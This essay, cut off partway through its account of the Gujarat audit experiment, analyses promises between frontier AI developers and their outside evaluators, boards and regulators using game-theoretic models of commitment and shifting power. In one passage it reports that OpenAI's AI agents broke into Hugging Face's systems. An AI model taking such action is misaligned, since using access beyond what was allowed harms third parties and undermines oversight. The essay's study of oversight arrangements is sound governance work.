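# Mutual commitments between AI developers and their overseers when control shifts quickly

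## Who controls what, and what each side promises

A small number of companies train the most capable AI models. Safety teams and board committees inside the companies check them, as do nonprofit research groups, government institutes, and state attorneys general. There is no agreed standard for what a company must show an outside reviewer or what the reviewer may publish, so the two sides rely largely on promises. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six systems of AI governance, treats the companies' voluntary commitments as the mechanism that operates in practice at the frontier of the technology.

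Either side can change its mind and act on it quickly. A company that gives researchers access to its systems can close their accounts the next day, and researchers who have read its training records can publish them or take them to a competitor just as fast. Yet each has to rely on the other from the start. The researchers commit weeks or months of work before they know whether they will be able to finish it, and the company reveals its secrets before it knows what they will write.

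The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are a good example. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed in November 2026 to send staff into OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for six weeks. The staff can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, the maker of Claude, feared that visiting evaluators would take proprietary information to competitors, according to Reuters reporting in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at another lab at the same time.

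### The parties and the problem between them

A developer is a company that trains and runs the most capable AI models, usually called a "lab" in the press. An overseer is anyone charged with checking or restraining a developer. An internal overseer, such as a safety team, board or trust, is part of the company's own structure. An outside evaluator is a separate organisation that assesses the developer's models or practices. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the purpose of such assessments as confirming, or adding evidence to, claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations. This purpose is fairly narrow, since the developer has usually made the claim first. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator whose staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems. Officials with legal powers are also overseers, though they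 seldom sign agreements with the developer.

A reciprocal commitment is a pair of promises in which each side agrees to do something in return for what the other does. A promise is credible if its maker will still have a reason or an obligation to keep it when the time comes. A promise can easily be sincere on the day it is signed without being credible.

A commitment problem arises when a deal that would suit both parties fails because one of them cannot credibly promise how it will act later. Suppose a developer is willing to open its training records to an evaluator that keeps the developer's methods confidential, and the evaluator is willing to do so. If nothing prevents the evaluator's staff from joining a competitor later, the developer limits access now, and the study is less thorough than either party wanted.

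### Who holds which part of the control

Each side's leverage is what it can do to the other if the other breaks a promise, and it depends on which parts of the system that side controls.

| Form of control | Who holds it | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Running the computers | The developer | Start, pause or stop training; open or close an evaluator's accounts |
| Holding the evidence | The developer, apart from the notes and test results that evaluators produce themselves | Choose which records others see and which details they may print |
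| Signing off releases | The developer's executives, with a board or safety committee above them where company rules provide for one | Release a model, delay it or reverse the decision |
| Speaking publicly | Everyone, though evaluators and employees only within the contracts they have signed | Warn, explain, contradict |
| Quitting | Employees and evaluators | Withdraw their work and their good name |
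| Imposing legal penalties | Courts, once an official or a contracting party brings a case | Order changes in conduct, take money |

A developer that controls the evidence can limit what readers are able to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how far Anthropic's own models speed up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to have information removed before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company used this right on a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, so nobody was misled, but readers cannot retrace the argument. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating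 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. The second reason concerns safety, so it is awkward for an overseer to dismiss.

The only control that developers have formally shared with internal overseers is the power to approve releases. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework left release decisions to the company's leadership but allowed the board to reverse them, according to CNN's *OpenAI says its board has final say on safety* (2023). The company later gave its Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board, the power to delay a release until the model meets safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. Outside evaluators have no comparable power, so a developer can release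 a model even if they report concerns about it.

Outside evaluators and employees cannot always report what they find. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and disclosed in its published note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. In 2024, whistleblowers complained that OpenAI had stopped staff from alerting the authorities to risks and had made them waive federal rights to whistleblower compensation. OpenAI responded by pointing to its whistleblower policy and its removal of non-disparagement terms from the departure process (ZDNET, *OpenAI shares safety updates after whistleblower complaints, lawmaker demands*). Employees can avoid some of these limits by quitting, but they can do so only once, and they can then no longer observe the problem that alarmed them.

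Legal penalties are the most severe tool overseers have, and probably the slowest. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an incident the company had disclosed in July. He asked a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It took almost four months after the disclosure just to file the case.

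The developer's main forms of control work continuously and take effect immediately. Most overseers' controls work late and in public, and using them often damages the relationship with the developer.

### The promises, paired

The usual promises fall into pairs, although the parties rarely set them out side by side.

- Access for confidentiality. The developer opens models, data and records, and the evaluator keeps secret whatever would help a competitor. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR received a version of the model without its usual guardrails and could read its raw chain of thought, the working text a model produces before it answers. The non-disclosure agreement was the other half of the exchange.
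- Freedom to publish for a chance to redact. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings under their later agreement for embedded work. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute those in public without revealing what they cover, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.
- Candour for care with what people say. Developers let employees talk to evaluators, and evaluators agree not to print office conversation as fact. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of Apollo Research, another evaluator working inside OpenAI. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if it can establish the finding independently or if OpenAI supplies an attestation, a formal statement confirming it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so.
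- Freedom from retaliation for use of the agreed channels. The developer undertakes not to punish people who raise concerns, and they undertake to raise them first with someone who can act. Transluce takes disputes to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and can also go to the committee directly.
- Early access for early warning. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, received ChatGPT Agent before its release and later attacked the released system. It found two new security flaws and built an attack that worked about half the time, as told in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).
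- A stop clause for a prompt decision. A stop clause is a promise to halt training, internal use or release when a stated condition, the trigger, is met. In return the overseer promises to decide by a deadline whether the developer may resume. A default rule settles what happens if nobody decides in time.

A complete stop clause is the rarest of these. OpenAI's 2023 framework had half of one. CNN reported that the company would release only models whose risk scored "medium" or lower after safeguards, and would keep developing only those scoring "high" or lower. Transluce's published terms cover access, money, staffing, disputes and publication, but include no promise by OpenAI to stop anything, whatever the evaluators find.

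Rost, following the political scientist Bovens, holds that accountability requires a competent body that can observe conduct, require the people responsible to justify it, and impose consequences if the justification fails. Most of the pairs above help with observation. Transluce's route to the board committee partly provides for justification. Only the stop clause attaches a consequence to a finding, which is a reason to look for such a clause first in any new agreement.

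The two sides also risk different things. A developer risks leaks of information such as training methods, which cannot be undone the way a withdrawal of access can. This explains much of developers' caution, which is reasonable. But the evaluator also risks something irreversible. Once it has lent its name to an assessment, the public may remember that it was involved but forget the assessment's limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) therefore calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions of its work an essential part of the deal.

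### How control shifts

The parties may have to keep their agreement after control has shifted between them. Technology can cause this shift, and three technical terms help to identify where it occurs.

An evaluator who sees only the finished product misses the model's earlier checkpoints, its reinforcement learning runs and its internal deployment. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one moment in its training. In a reinforcement learning run, the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the developer, whether or not the public ever gets it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February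 to March 2026)*, four developers provided access to their most capable internal models.

The developer gains control whenever a model becomes more capable, or goes into internal use, before anyone outside has examined it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By then Anthropic had finished training two more internal models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. An agreement that names particular models can be out of date before the evaluators finish their report.

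Incidents shift leverage toward overseers. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" after details emerged of how the company's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). For a few weeks after such an event, refusing to let overseers in looks like an admission of fault, so overseers can obtain terms that developers would not have offered a few months earlier.

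That leverage can disappear just as fast. A new financing round can bring in investors who want releases on schedule, a dismissal can remove the person who knew where to look for problems, and a competitor's launch can mean losing customers with every week of caution. The best-known reversal happened at OpenAI, where the board could fire the chief executive, on paper the strongest power an overseer can have over an executive. The board ousted Altman in November 2023, but within five days the company had reinstated him and overhauled the board, as CNN recalled a month later.

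### When a promise fails

Broken promises look much alike from outside, but they call for different remedies depending on whether the party honestly changed its mind, was unable to do what it promised, or deliberately broke its word.

Some promises ought to change. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends developers' if-then commitments as rough first versions for the company to try out and correct. Under such a commitment, a company takes a given precaution if a model reaches a given level of capability. On this view, a company that never revised its commitments would be cause for worry. A party that honestly changes its mind should give notice, explain its reasons, and renegotiate whatever the other side gave in return. Punishing every revision would teach developers to write promises too vague to need revising. The obvious weakness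 of this argument is that a company under commercial pressure can describe any retreat as learning, so it should at least have to give notice before the promise falls due.

Overseers and developers are both often unable to keep their promises. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the public had only the company's assurance that they worked. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, feared that companies would break their safety policies, at least in spirit, because dangerous capabilities would arrive before they had prepared suitable protections. Fines do little to help a party that lacks staff or time. More capacity helps, as does a default rule that delays release until someone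 has run the test.

In a deliberate breach, a party that could keep its promise chooses not to, while hoping to retain the benefit of having made it. The remedy is to penalize the breach through publicity, withdrawal of cooperation, or a lawsuit. Undisputed cases are hard to find, partly because developers draft their own promises. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety test results, despite a commitment to the Biden White House to publish reports for significant new models. Some argued that the wording didn't require Google to publish the report at the same time as the model, and the publication Transformer acknowledged that Google might not have technically broken its word.

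OpenAI's November 2026 agreements are similarly hard to classify. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed see the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. thezvi agrees that the terms fall short of the pledge but hopes the pilots will serve as a bridge. The broader assessment that OpenAI and Transluce plan for early 2027 will provide some evidence for one view or the other. Altman's pledge had no deadline, so OpenAI can keep describing it as unfinished indefinitely.

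## Working out whether a promise will hold

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how sincerely Altman meant his pledge of access, but it is easier to judge whether the company will have a reason to honour it next year. Economists and political scientists have studied questions like this since the 1950s, mostly about wages, debts and wars.

Two conditions from that work are simple enough to use here, since each needs only a few numbers. The repeated-dealing condition applies while the relationship stays much as it is, and the shifting-power condition applies when one side is about to grow stronger. Nobody can measure the numbers well for AI developers and their overseers, but even rough guesses help find the weak part of a deal.

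### Binding oneself

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of choice. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller has little reason to believe him if he just says $16,000 is his limit, because any buyer would say that. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, his claim becomes true, and a seller who understands the bet will accept $16,000. The seller's only alternative is to pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, which is harder if the buyer has bet with many people.

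The same ability makes promises possible. Corporations have a legal "right" to be sued, and Schelling pointed out that they need it to borrow money or sign contracts, even though it sounds like a burden.

The person who receives a promise can waive it. The house buyer's bet works because the seller cannot release him from it. If a developer promises only its evaluator that it will wait for test results, the evaluator can waive the promise, and an evaluator that depends on the developer for access will feel some pressure to do so. If the developer has also made the promise to a regulator, it is still bound after the evaluator waives it.

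*Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) distinguishes credible commitments, which are reciprocal acts that safeguard a relationship, from credible threats, which are one-sided attempts to seize an advantage. The hostages in its subtitle are valuable things that a party hands over and will lose if it breaks its word. For example, a developer could deposit money with a trustee, who would give it to charity if the developer cut off promised access. The money should not go to the evaluator, who would then profit from declaring a breach.

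People who want to back a promise with a hostage do not always have one to offer. Schelling described a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but fears that the victim will talk. The victim would gladly promise silence, but the kidnapper has no reason to believe him unless he confesses to something the kidnapper could use to blackmail him.

Rulers also struggle to make believable promises, because no court can hold them to their word. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, studied England after the revolution of 1688. Once Parliament controlled taxation and the Crown could no longer change the terms of its loans alone, lenders lent the government far more money. Earlier rulers had encouraged merchants to form guilds with definite rights, which made the rulers' promises to merchants believable, and trade grew afterwards, according to adambrown.info's *Greif, Milgrom,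 and Weingast, Coordination, commitment, and enforcement*. OpenAI did something comparable when it let a board committee delay its releases. The guilds also show a risk of this approach, because those that outlived their purpose often used their position to enrich themselves.

The general argument for binding oneself is that it can make the other side accept deals it would otherwise refuse. The arguments against it are that a party loses flexibility and may bind itself in order to force the other to give way. A developer that announces a launch date and promises it to customers has made it harder for itself to wait. Its overseer must then approve the model or take the blame for a public failure. An overseer can do the same by announcing that it will never approve a model without a particular test. Schelling noted that if each side binds itself before it learns of the other's commitment, they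 end in a stalemate that neither wanted.

### When future dealings are enough

In most promises between developers and evaluators, neither side hands over anything it would lose by breaking its word, and many of these promises would be hard to enforce in court. Schelling thought that many agreements hold only because a party that cheated would lose future opportunities worth more than what it gained. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy developed this idea for firms as relational contracts, informal agreements that the parties keep because they value the future relationship.

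The condition takes a few lines to derive. Suppose that cooperation is worth v to a party in each period, compared with having no relationship at all. If the party breaks its word, it gains g once, on top of that period's v, and the other side never deals with it again. A benefit next period counts for less than the same benefit now, so the party multiplies it by a weight d between 0 and 1. A benefit two periods away gets the weight d², and so on. By breaking its word the party loses

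dv + d²v + d³v + … = dv/(1 − d)

and it therefore keeps its word if

g ≤ dv/(1 − d).

Suppose outside testing is worth 2 per period to a developer, because testers find flaws that its own staff miss and customers like to see them there. Closing the testers' accounts and releasing a model early would bring in 10. If d is 0.9, the limit on the right is 18 and the promise holds. If d is 0.8, the limit is 8 and the promise fails. The promise holds only when d is above about 0.83.

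The weight d reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be a next period. Suppose the developer would weight next period at 0.95 if it were certain to arrive, and puts the chance that the evaluator will still exist by then at 95 percent. Multiplying the two gives a d of about 0.90 and a limit of about 18.5. If doubts about the evaluator's funding lower that chance to 85 percent, d falls to about 0.81 and the limit to 8.4. The developer now gains by breaking a promise that it was better off keeping a week earlier, although nothing about the developer has changed.

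A fixed end date is even worse. In the last week of a six-week pilot, neither side risks losing future cooperation by cheating unless both expect another project. If both can see that promises may not hold in the last week, they also have less reason to behave well the week before. The broader assessment that OpenAI and Transluce plan for early 2027 therefore already helps, because each would put it at risk by cheating during the pilot.

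The condition must hold for each party separately, using that party's own numbers. A developer may have strong reasons to keep cooperating with an evaluator, but the developer's high v does not reduce g for evaluator staff who are weighing large offers from a competitor.

The derivation also assumes that the injured side would end the relationship. An evaluator that leaves loses its access, and the public loses whatever the evaluator would have found, so a developer may doubt that it would leave. Schelling saw the same problem in foreign aid. Ending a whole programme would hurt the donor so much that the recipient might not believe the threat, but the recipient would believe a threat to make a small cut for each small misuse. An evaluator might similarly threaten to drop one joint project, or to mention a refused request in its next report.

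Promises can be divided into small steps in the same way. In another of Schelling's examples, two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives second is tempted to keep the money, so neither wants to go first. If they give in many small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment, and each can stop as soon as the other does. In the formula, the instalments make g small at every step. A developer and an evaluator who have never worked together could begin with one old model and a few records, then move on to current systems once both have kept the terms.

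### When power is about to shift

Repeated dealing cannot help a party that will not survive the first breach, however patient the parties are. Fearon illustrates this in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The victim cannot punish the shooter by refusing to cooperate next time. An internal safety team is in much the same position if the company breaks a promise to the team and then dissolves it.

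Open conflict is puzzling because it destroys value, so some settlement would always leave both sides better off. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, compares the puzzle to an older one about strikes. Part of the explanation is that each side has private information about its own strength and a motive to exaggerate it, so neither believes the other's claims. But Fearon showed that two sides can fight even when they agree exactly about who is stronger, if one of them is about to gain strength and cannot credibly promise not to use it.

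Suppose two sides share something worth 1 in each period, and one side is getting weaker. The weakening side can start a conflict now and win everything from then on with probability p1, or it can wait and start one next period with a lower probability of winning, p2. Conflict permanently destroys a fraction c of the value. Fighting now is therefore worth p1(1 − c)/(1 − d) to the weakening side, where d is the discount factor per period.

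If it waits, the most it can receive in this period is everything, which is 1. From next period the rising side sets the terms. It will offer just enough to make a conflict pointless, which is p2(1 − c)/(1 − d), and the weakening side gives that a weight of d today. So the weakening side uses its leverage now if

p1(1 − c)/(1 − d) > 1 + d × p2(1 − c)/(1 − d).

Multiplying by (1 − d) and moving the last term to the left gives

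(1 − c)(p1 − d × p2) > 1 − d.

The assumption that the rising side sets the later terms comes from Fearon, but he subtracted a fixed cost of war. The proportional loss c comes from *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006).

With d at 0.9 and c at 0.2, the limit on the right is 0.1. If the weakening side's chances fall from 0.6 to 0.55, the left side is 0.084 and the deal stands. If they fall from 0.6 to 0.1, the left side is 0.408 and the deal breaks, even though both sides know that fighting will lose them a fifth of everything.

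Powell's own limit is looser. He argues that the rising side could credibly promise everything except what it could win by fighting. The weakening side can keep whatever the two save by not fighting later. This changes the right-hand side to 1 − d(1 − c), which is 0.28 with the same numbers.

| Weakening side's chance, now and next period | Left-hand side | Rising side keeps the later saving (limit 0.1) | Weakening side keeps it (limit 0.28) |
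|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, then 0.55 | 0.084 | Stands | Stands |
| 0.6, then 0.4 | 0.192 | Breaks | Stands |
| 0.6, then 0.1 | 0.408 | Breaks | Breaks |

Starting from 0.6, the two limits give different answers only if the later chance lies between about 0.28 and 0.53. Many realistic cases could fall in that range, where the answer depends on who writes the next agreement. An overseer that expects to weaken should therefore care a lot about how the agreement is renewed. If the present terms continue until both sides sign new ones, the side gaining power cannot simply dictate the new terms.

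Greater patience, meaning a higher d, has opposite effects in the two conditions. It makes repeated dealing safer because the future relationship counts for more, but it also makes a side give more weight to its coming weakness. With d at 0.95 instead of 0.9, even the small slip from 0.6 to 0.55 breaks the deal under the stricter limit, since the left side is 0.062 and the right side is only 0.05.

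Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, explains how the two results fit together. Cooperation can break down when strength shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by avoiding a fight. If the parties' strength never changes, this condition can't be met, and sufficiently patient parties can always sustain cooperation. Powell found this mechanism in separate studies of coups, civil wars, preventive wars and party politics.

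Fearon adds that the weakening side fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side is stronger, not because it expects an attack.

### What conflict means for a developer and its overseer

These papers are mostly about governments, so applying them to AI companies is only illustrative. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to advanced AI, but it is about states racing to build superintelligence.

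"Conflict" between a developer and an overseer would mean blocking a release, going public, resigning, suing or cutting off access. The thing they share is control over how the developer builds and uses its models. The chance of prevailing is the chance that such a step changes the outcome and that the change lasts. The loss c covers delayed products, ruined working relationships and safety work that stops because the people doing it have left.

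The chance of prevailing (p1) can be much lower than the formal rules suggest. Anyone who had read only OpenAI's rules before its board dismissed Altman in 2023 would have greatly overestimated it.

In the first case, the overseer is losing power. A safety team knows that the company can hardly finish its current model without them, but that the next model will do much of their work. If they threaten to resign, their chance of forcing a change is 0.6 now and will be 0.1 in a year. The company offers them a strong voice in all later decisions. On the numbers above, they should resign or go public now even if the offer is sincere, because in a year the company will have little reason to listen to them.

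A developer can also be the weakening side. Suppose it knows of a serious incident that it must disclose next month. It has a 0.7 chance of winning a dispute over access now, and expects a 0.3 chance after the disclosure. The left side of the condition is 0.344, which is above both limits. The developer therefore has a reason to release its model, or to lock evaluators into narrow terms, before the news comes out. It would have no such reason ahead of an incident that nobody foresaw.

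Once the incident is public, the overseer is strong, but probably not for long. Powell (2004) describes a model of civil war by Fearon in which rebels face a temporarily weak government. The government is willing to make concessions over several years in return for peace, but the rebels know that it will recover and stop making them, so they fight while it is weak. An overseer in the weeks after an incident has a similar reason to prefer things the developer can hand over at once, such as working accounts and a signed contract, over a plan for the coming year. The gap between Altman's pledge and the November terms fits this pattern, though it also fits OpenAI's account of a gradual start.

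Moving first can be an advantage. A developer that closes accounts before the evaluators have saved their notes may win a dispute it would otherwise lose, and so may an evaluator that publishes before the developer can ask for redactions. Powell (2006) treats restraint in this situation as a shift in power, because a side that holds back lets the other move first. In his model, when fighting destroys a fifth of the value at stake, no peaceful division is stable if striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. A notice period before either side closes accounts or publishes reduces that advantage.

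A party can use its leverage without an open fight. Powell (2004) also discusses de Figueiredo's work on parties that expect to lose office. Such a party may protect its policies with procedures that its successors will find hard to undo, even though the procedures make the policies less effective. De Figueiredo found that where American fiscal conservatives were politically weak, they were more likely to propose a line-item veto, which lets an executive strike out single items of spending. A safety-minded board majority that expects new investors to replace it has the same reason to write rigid rules while it can. Executives who find those rules clumsy may be right, but the board might have accepted more flexible ones if it had trusted its successors.

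### What each kind of device changes

The usual ways of strengthening a promise act on different quantities, so a device that suits one weakness can be useless against another.

| Device | Quantity it changes | Example | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps | Lowers g, the gain from breach at each step | Access to old models before current ones | Some information is valuable only as a whole |
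| Deposit or other hostage | Lowers g, because a cheat forfeits the deposit | Money held by a trustee | The holder may want to keep it |
| Further projects, or a wider audience | Raises v, the value of staying trusted | Other developers hire the same evaluator | The audience may never learn of the breach |
| Secure funding and long terms | Raises d, the weight on the next period | A multi-year grant to the evaluator | Higher d also makes a foreseen loss of strength matter more |
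| Powers that grow with the technology | Raises p2, the weakening side's later chance | Automatic access to each new internal model | The developer may redefine what counts as a new model |
| Protected renewal | Lets the weakening side keep more of the later saving | Old terms continue until both sides agree on new ones | Outdated terms may survive as well |
| Payment in advance | Raises the most that the weakening side can receive now | An endowment for an outside evaluator | Control over future models cannot be handed over today |
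| Notice before action | Lowers the advantage of moving first | Thirty days' warning before closing accounts | Delay may be dangerous in an emergency |

A large enough payment in advance can make a deal hold when control shifts quickly. In the derivation, the weakening side can receive at most 1 in the current period. If the rising side could hand over more at once, a deal would hold even when the overseer's chance drops from 0.6 to 0.1, provided the overseer received about 4.1 periods' worth of value up front. Money can be paid this way, so an endowment would suit an evaluator that mainly fears for its budget. An overseer that cares about how the developer trains its next three models needs something else, because the developer can't deliver those decisions in advance.

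Making conflict more damaging for everyone is less dependable. In the same case, if the rising side takes all the later savings, the overseer prefers to wait only once c reaches about 0.8, whereas about 0.29 is enough if the overseer keeps those savings. Evaluators may therefore speak out despite severe contractual penalties meant to keep them quiet if the developer remains free to dictate the next agreement.

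Fearon suggests that a state that grows stronger may do well to transfer some of its new strength to its rival, since this removes the rival's reason to attack. He sees an example in the old diplomatic practice of "compensation", in which a power that gained territory was expected to let others gain some too. For a developer, this would mean expanding what overseers can see or block whenever its models become more capable.

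Concessions can shift power, as when a state gives up high ground. According to Powell (2006), Fearon later showed that two states can then avoid war if each small concession changes their strength only a little, but they fight if a single concession causes a jump. In Powell's version of the model, the jump has to be fairly large, at least 0.25 when conflict destroys a fifth of the value. For a developer, opening all the training records on one day might cause such a jump, which is another argument for staged access.

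### Where the model can mislead

Even with perfect numbers, nobody should expect to predict a particular dispute. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a single war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Powell warned in 2004 that his models don't explain what causes the shifts in power, and he doubted that differences in economic growth move military power quickly enough to cause wars in this way. He found the best direct evidence in legislatures, where an election can change who holds power overnight. AI companies may be closer to legislatures than to armies, since a board vote or a new model can also shift power overnight, but no one has tested the theory on them. The conditions are better used to compare two drafts of an agreement than to forecast what a company will do.

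Groups within a company can also have different interests. Powell (2006) models a government with two factions, and shows that the ruling faction may choose a war that is bad for the country because victory would keep it in office. The same could happen in a company. In an invented example, two groups of executives compete for control, and the group out of power always gets a fifth of the company's benefits. The group in charge has a 0.5 chance of staying there if it settles with the overseers. If it fights them, it has a 0.6 chance of winning, and a win would raise its chance of staying in charge to 0.9. Conflict again destroys a fifth of the value. The group in charge then expects 0.355 from fighting and at most 0.34 from settling, even though the overseers would be willing to give the company as a whole more than it can expect from fighting.

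We can answer this by applying both conditions to whoever will make the decision. If a company plans decades ahead but the executive who can close an evaluator's accounts expects to leave next spring, the executive's d is the one to use. Divided authority within an organization sometimes makes a promise more likely to hold. Schelling observed that an agent is a very firm negotiator when his board has given him fixed instructions and cannot meet again for months. Similarly, nobody can persuade a safety lead to waive a test if the lead has no authority to do so.

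The repeated-dealing condition can account for breaches that go unseen, since a lower chance of detection lowers the limit in proportion and a penalty raises it. Agreeing on what to observe is harder. Schelling noted that parties who cannot watch the conduct they care about must base their bargain on something they can see, as an employer does when he pays a salesman by sales instead of effort. A promise to "take safety seriously" has to become a promise to run certain tests by certain dates, but a developer can then meet the visible target while neglecting its purpose.

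A model built on gains and losses can also account for people who keep promises because they think it right, since a person who would hate to break her word has a lower g. But others cannot see her g. Schelling imagined a society in which some people regard "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. They can make promises that nobody else can, but only if the others know who they are. Because a reputation for integrity is useful, people without integrity have a reason to imitate those who have it. People who believe in keeping a promise also leave or lose their jobs. A sensible test is to ask whether the promise would survive if an ordinary manager under ordinary pressure took over tomorrow. If it would not, the other side is relying on one person, which may be reasonable for a few months but hardly for several generations of AI models.

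Both sides should worry most that a binding promise can commit its maker to the wrong thing. A developer might commit to a test that turns out to measure nothing important, or to a threshold that every model will soon pass harmlessly. Karnofsky defends early commitments as rough drafts because of this kind of ignorance, which is also a reason not to make them irrevocable.

The best answer is to make the rules for changing a promise stricter than its terms. A developer can keep the right to replace a bad test while giving up the right to do so alone, at short notice, or after it has seen the results. Schelling's advice about release also applies here. If one friendly evaluator can cancel the promise, the developer will be tempted to pressure that evaluator, but if ten organisations must all consent, a mistaken promise may last for years. A small group that includes someone with nothing to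 gain from the release seems a fair compromise, provided that such a person can be found and that someone other than the developer chooses them.

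## Choosing and paying an outside evaluator

Developers usually choose their own evaluators. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord at the White House promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". It was unclear who would pay these evaluators and whom they would report to, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the balance of power between evaluators and companies as lopsided.

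A developer that picks its evaluator can pick a lenient one, or not invite a strict one back. Generous access doesn't help much if the evaluator is reluctant to use it, so it makes sense to settle who chooses and pays the evaluator before settling the terms of access.

### How dependence works without a bribe

Money is the most obvious tie between an evaluator and a developer. Many evaluators are small organisations that could easily come to rely on one developer's fees, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* treats such reliance as an inherent conflict of interest. But an evaluator that takes no fees still needs the developer to give it access. METR's website lists six reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, risk reports and monitoring systems between March and early November 2026, and METR could hardly have done most of them without Anthropic's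 cooperation.

The prospect of future dealings that makes promises hold can also make an evaluator timid. Suppose access is worth 3 per period to an evaluator that weights each period 0.9 times as much as the one before. If it lost access for good, it would lose 0.9 × 3/0.1, or 27. If a harsh report raises the chance of that by 20 percentage points, the evaluator's expected loss is 5.4, almost two periods' worth of access, even if the developer never threatens anything. A reputation for candour may bring in enough donations to outweigh this loss, but donors cannot replace the access.

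Evaluators' staff may also hope to work for the developer. Hashim (2026) notes in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that median salaries for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics range from $80,000 to $124,000, and that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. He thinks access to the companies' work may tempt outside experts even more than the pay. His examples are academics, but developers want evaluators' skills at least as much.

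Donations from a developer's employees can tie an evaluator to the developer even when the company gives nothing. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 6 percent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32 percent from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, and the larger share came from employees of OpenAI's main rival. A conflict of interest could therefore make an evaluator too harsh or too lenient.

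Friendships and shared boards are harder to measure. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links among evaluators, AI companies and the charities that fund AI safety work. One METR board member, for example, was previously METR's chief operating officer and a founding adviser at Transluce. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, but they mean that evaluators who are supposed to check one another's work may be old colleagues.

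### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether different rules would help comes from audits of industrial pollution in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment conducted with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, with readings from three visits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

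The system already had strict rules on paper. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors were probably reporting readings they hadn't taken.

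The sample was all 473 plants eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 in a treatment group and left 240 under the old system. They changed four things for the treatment group:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random, and the plants had to accept them.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
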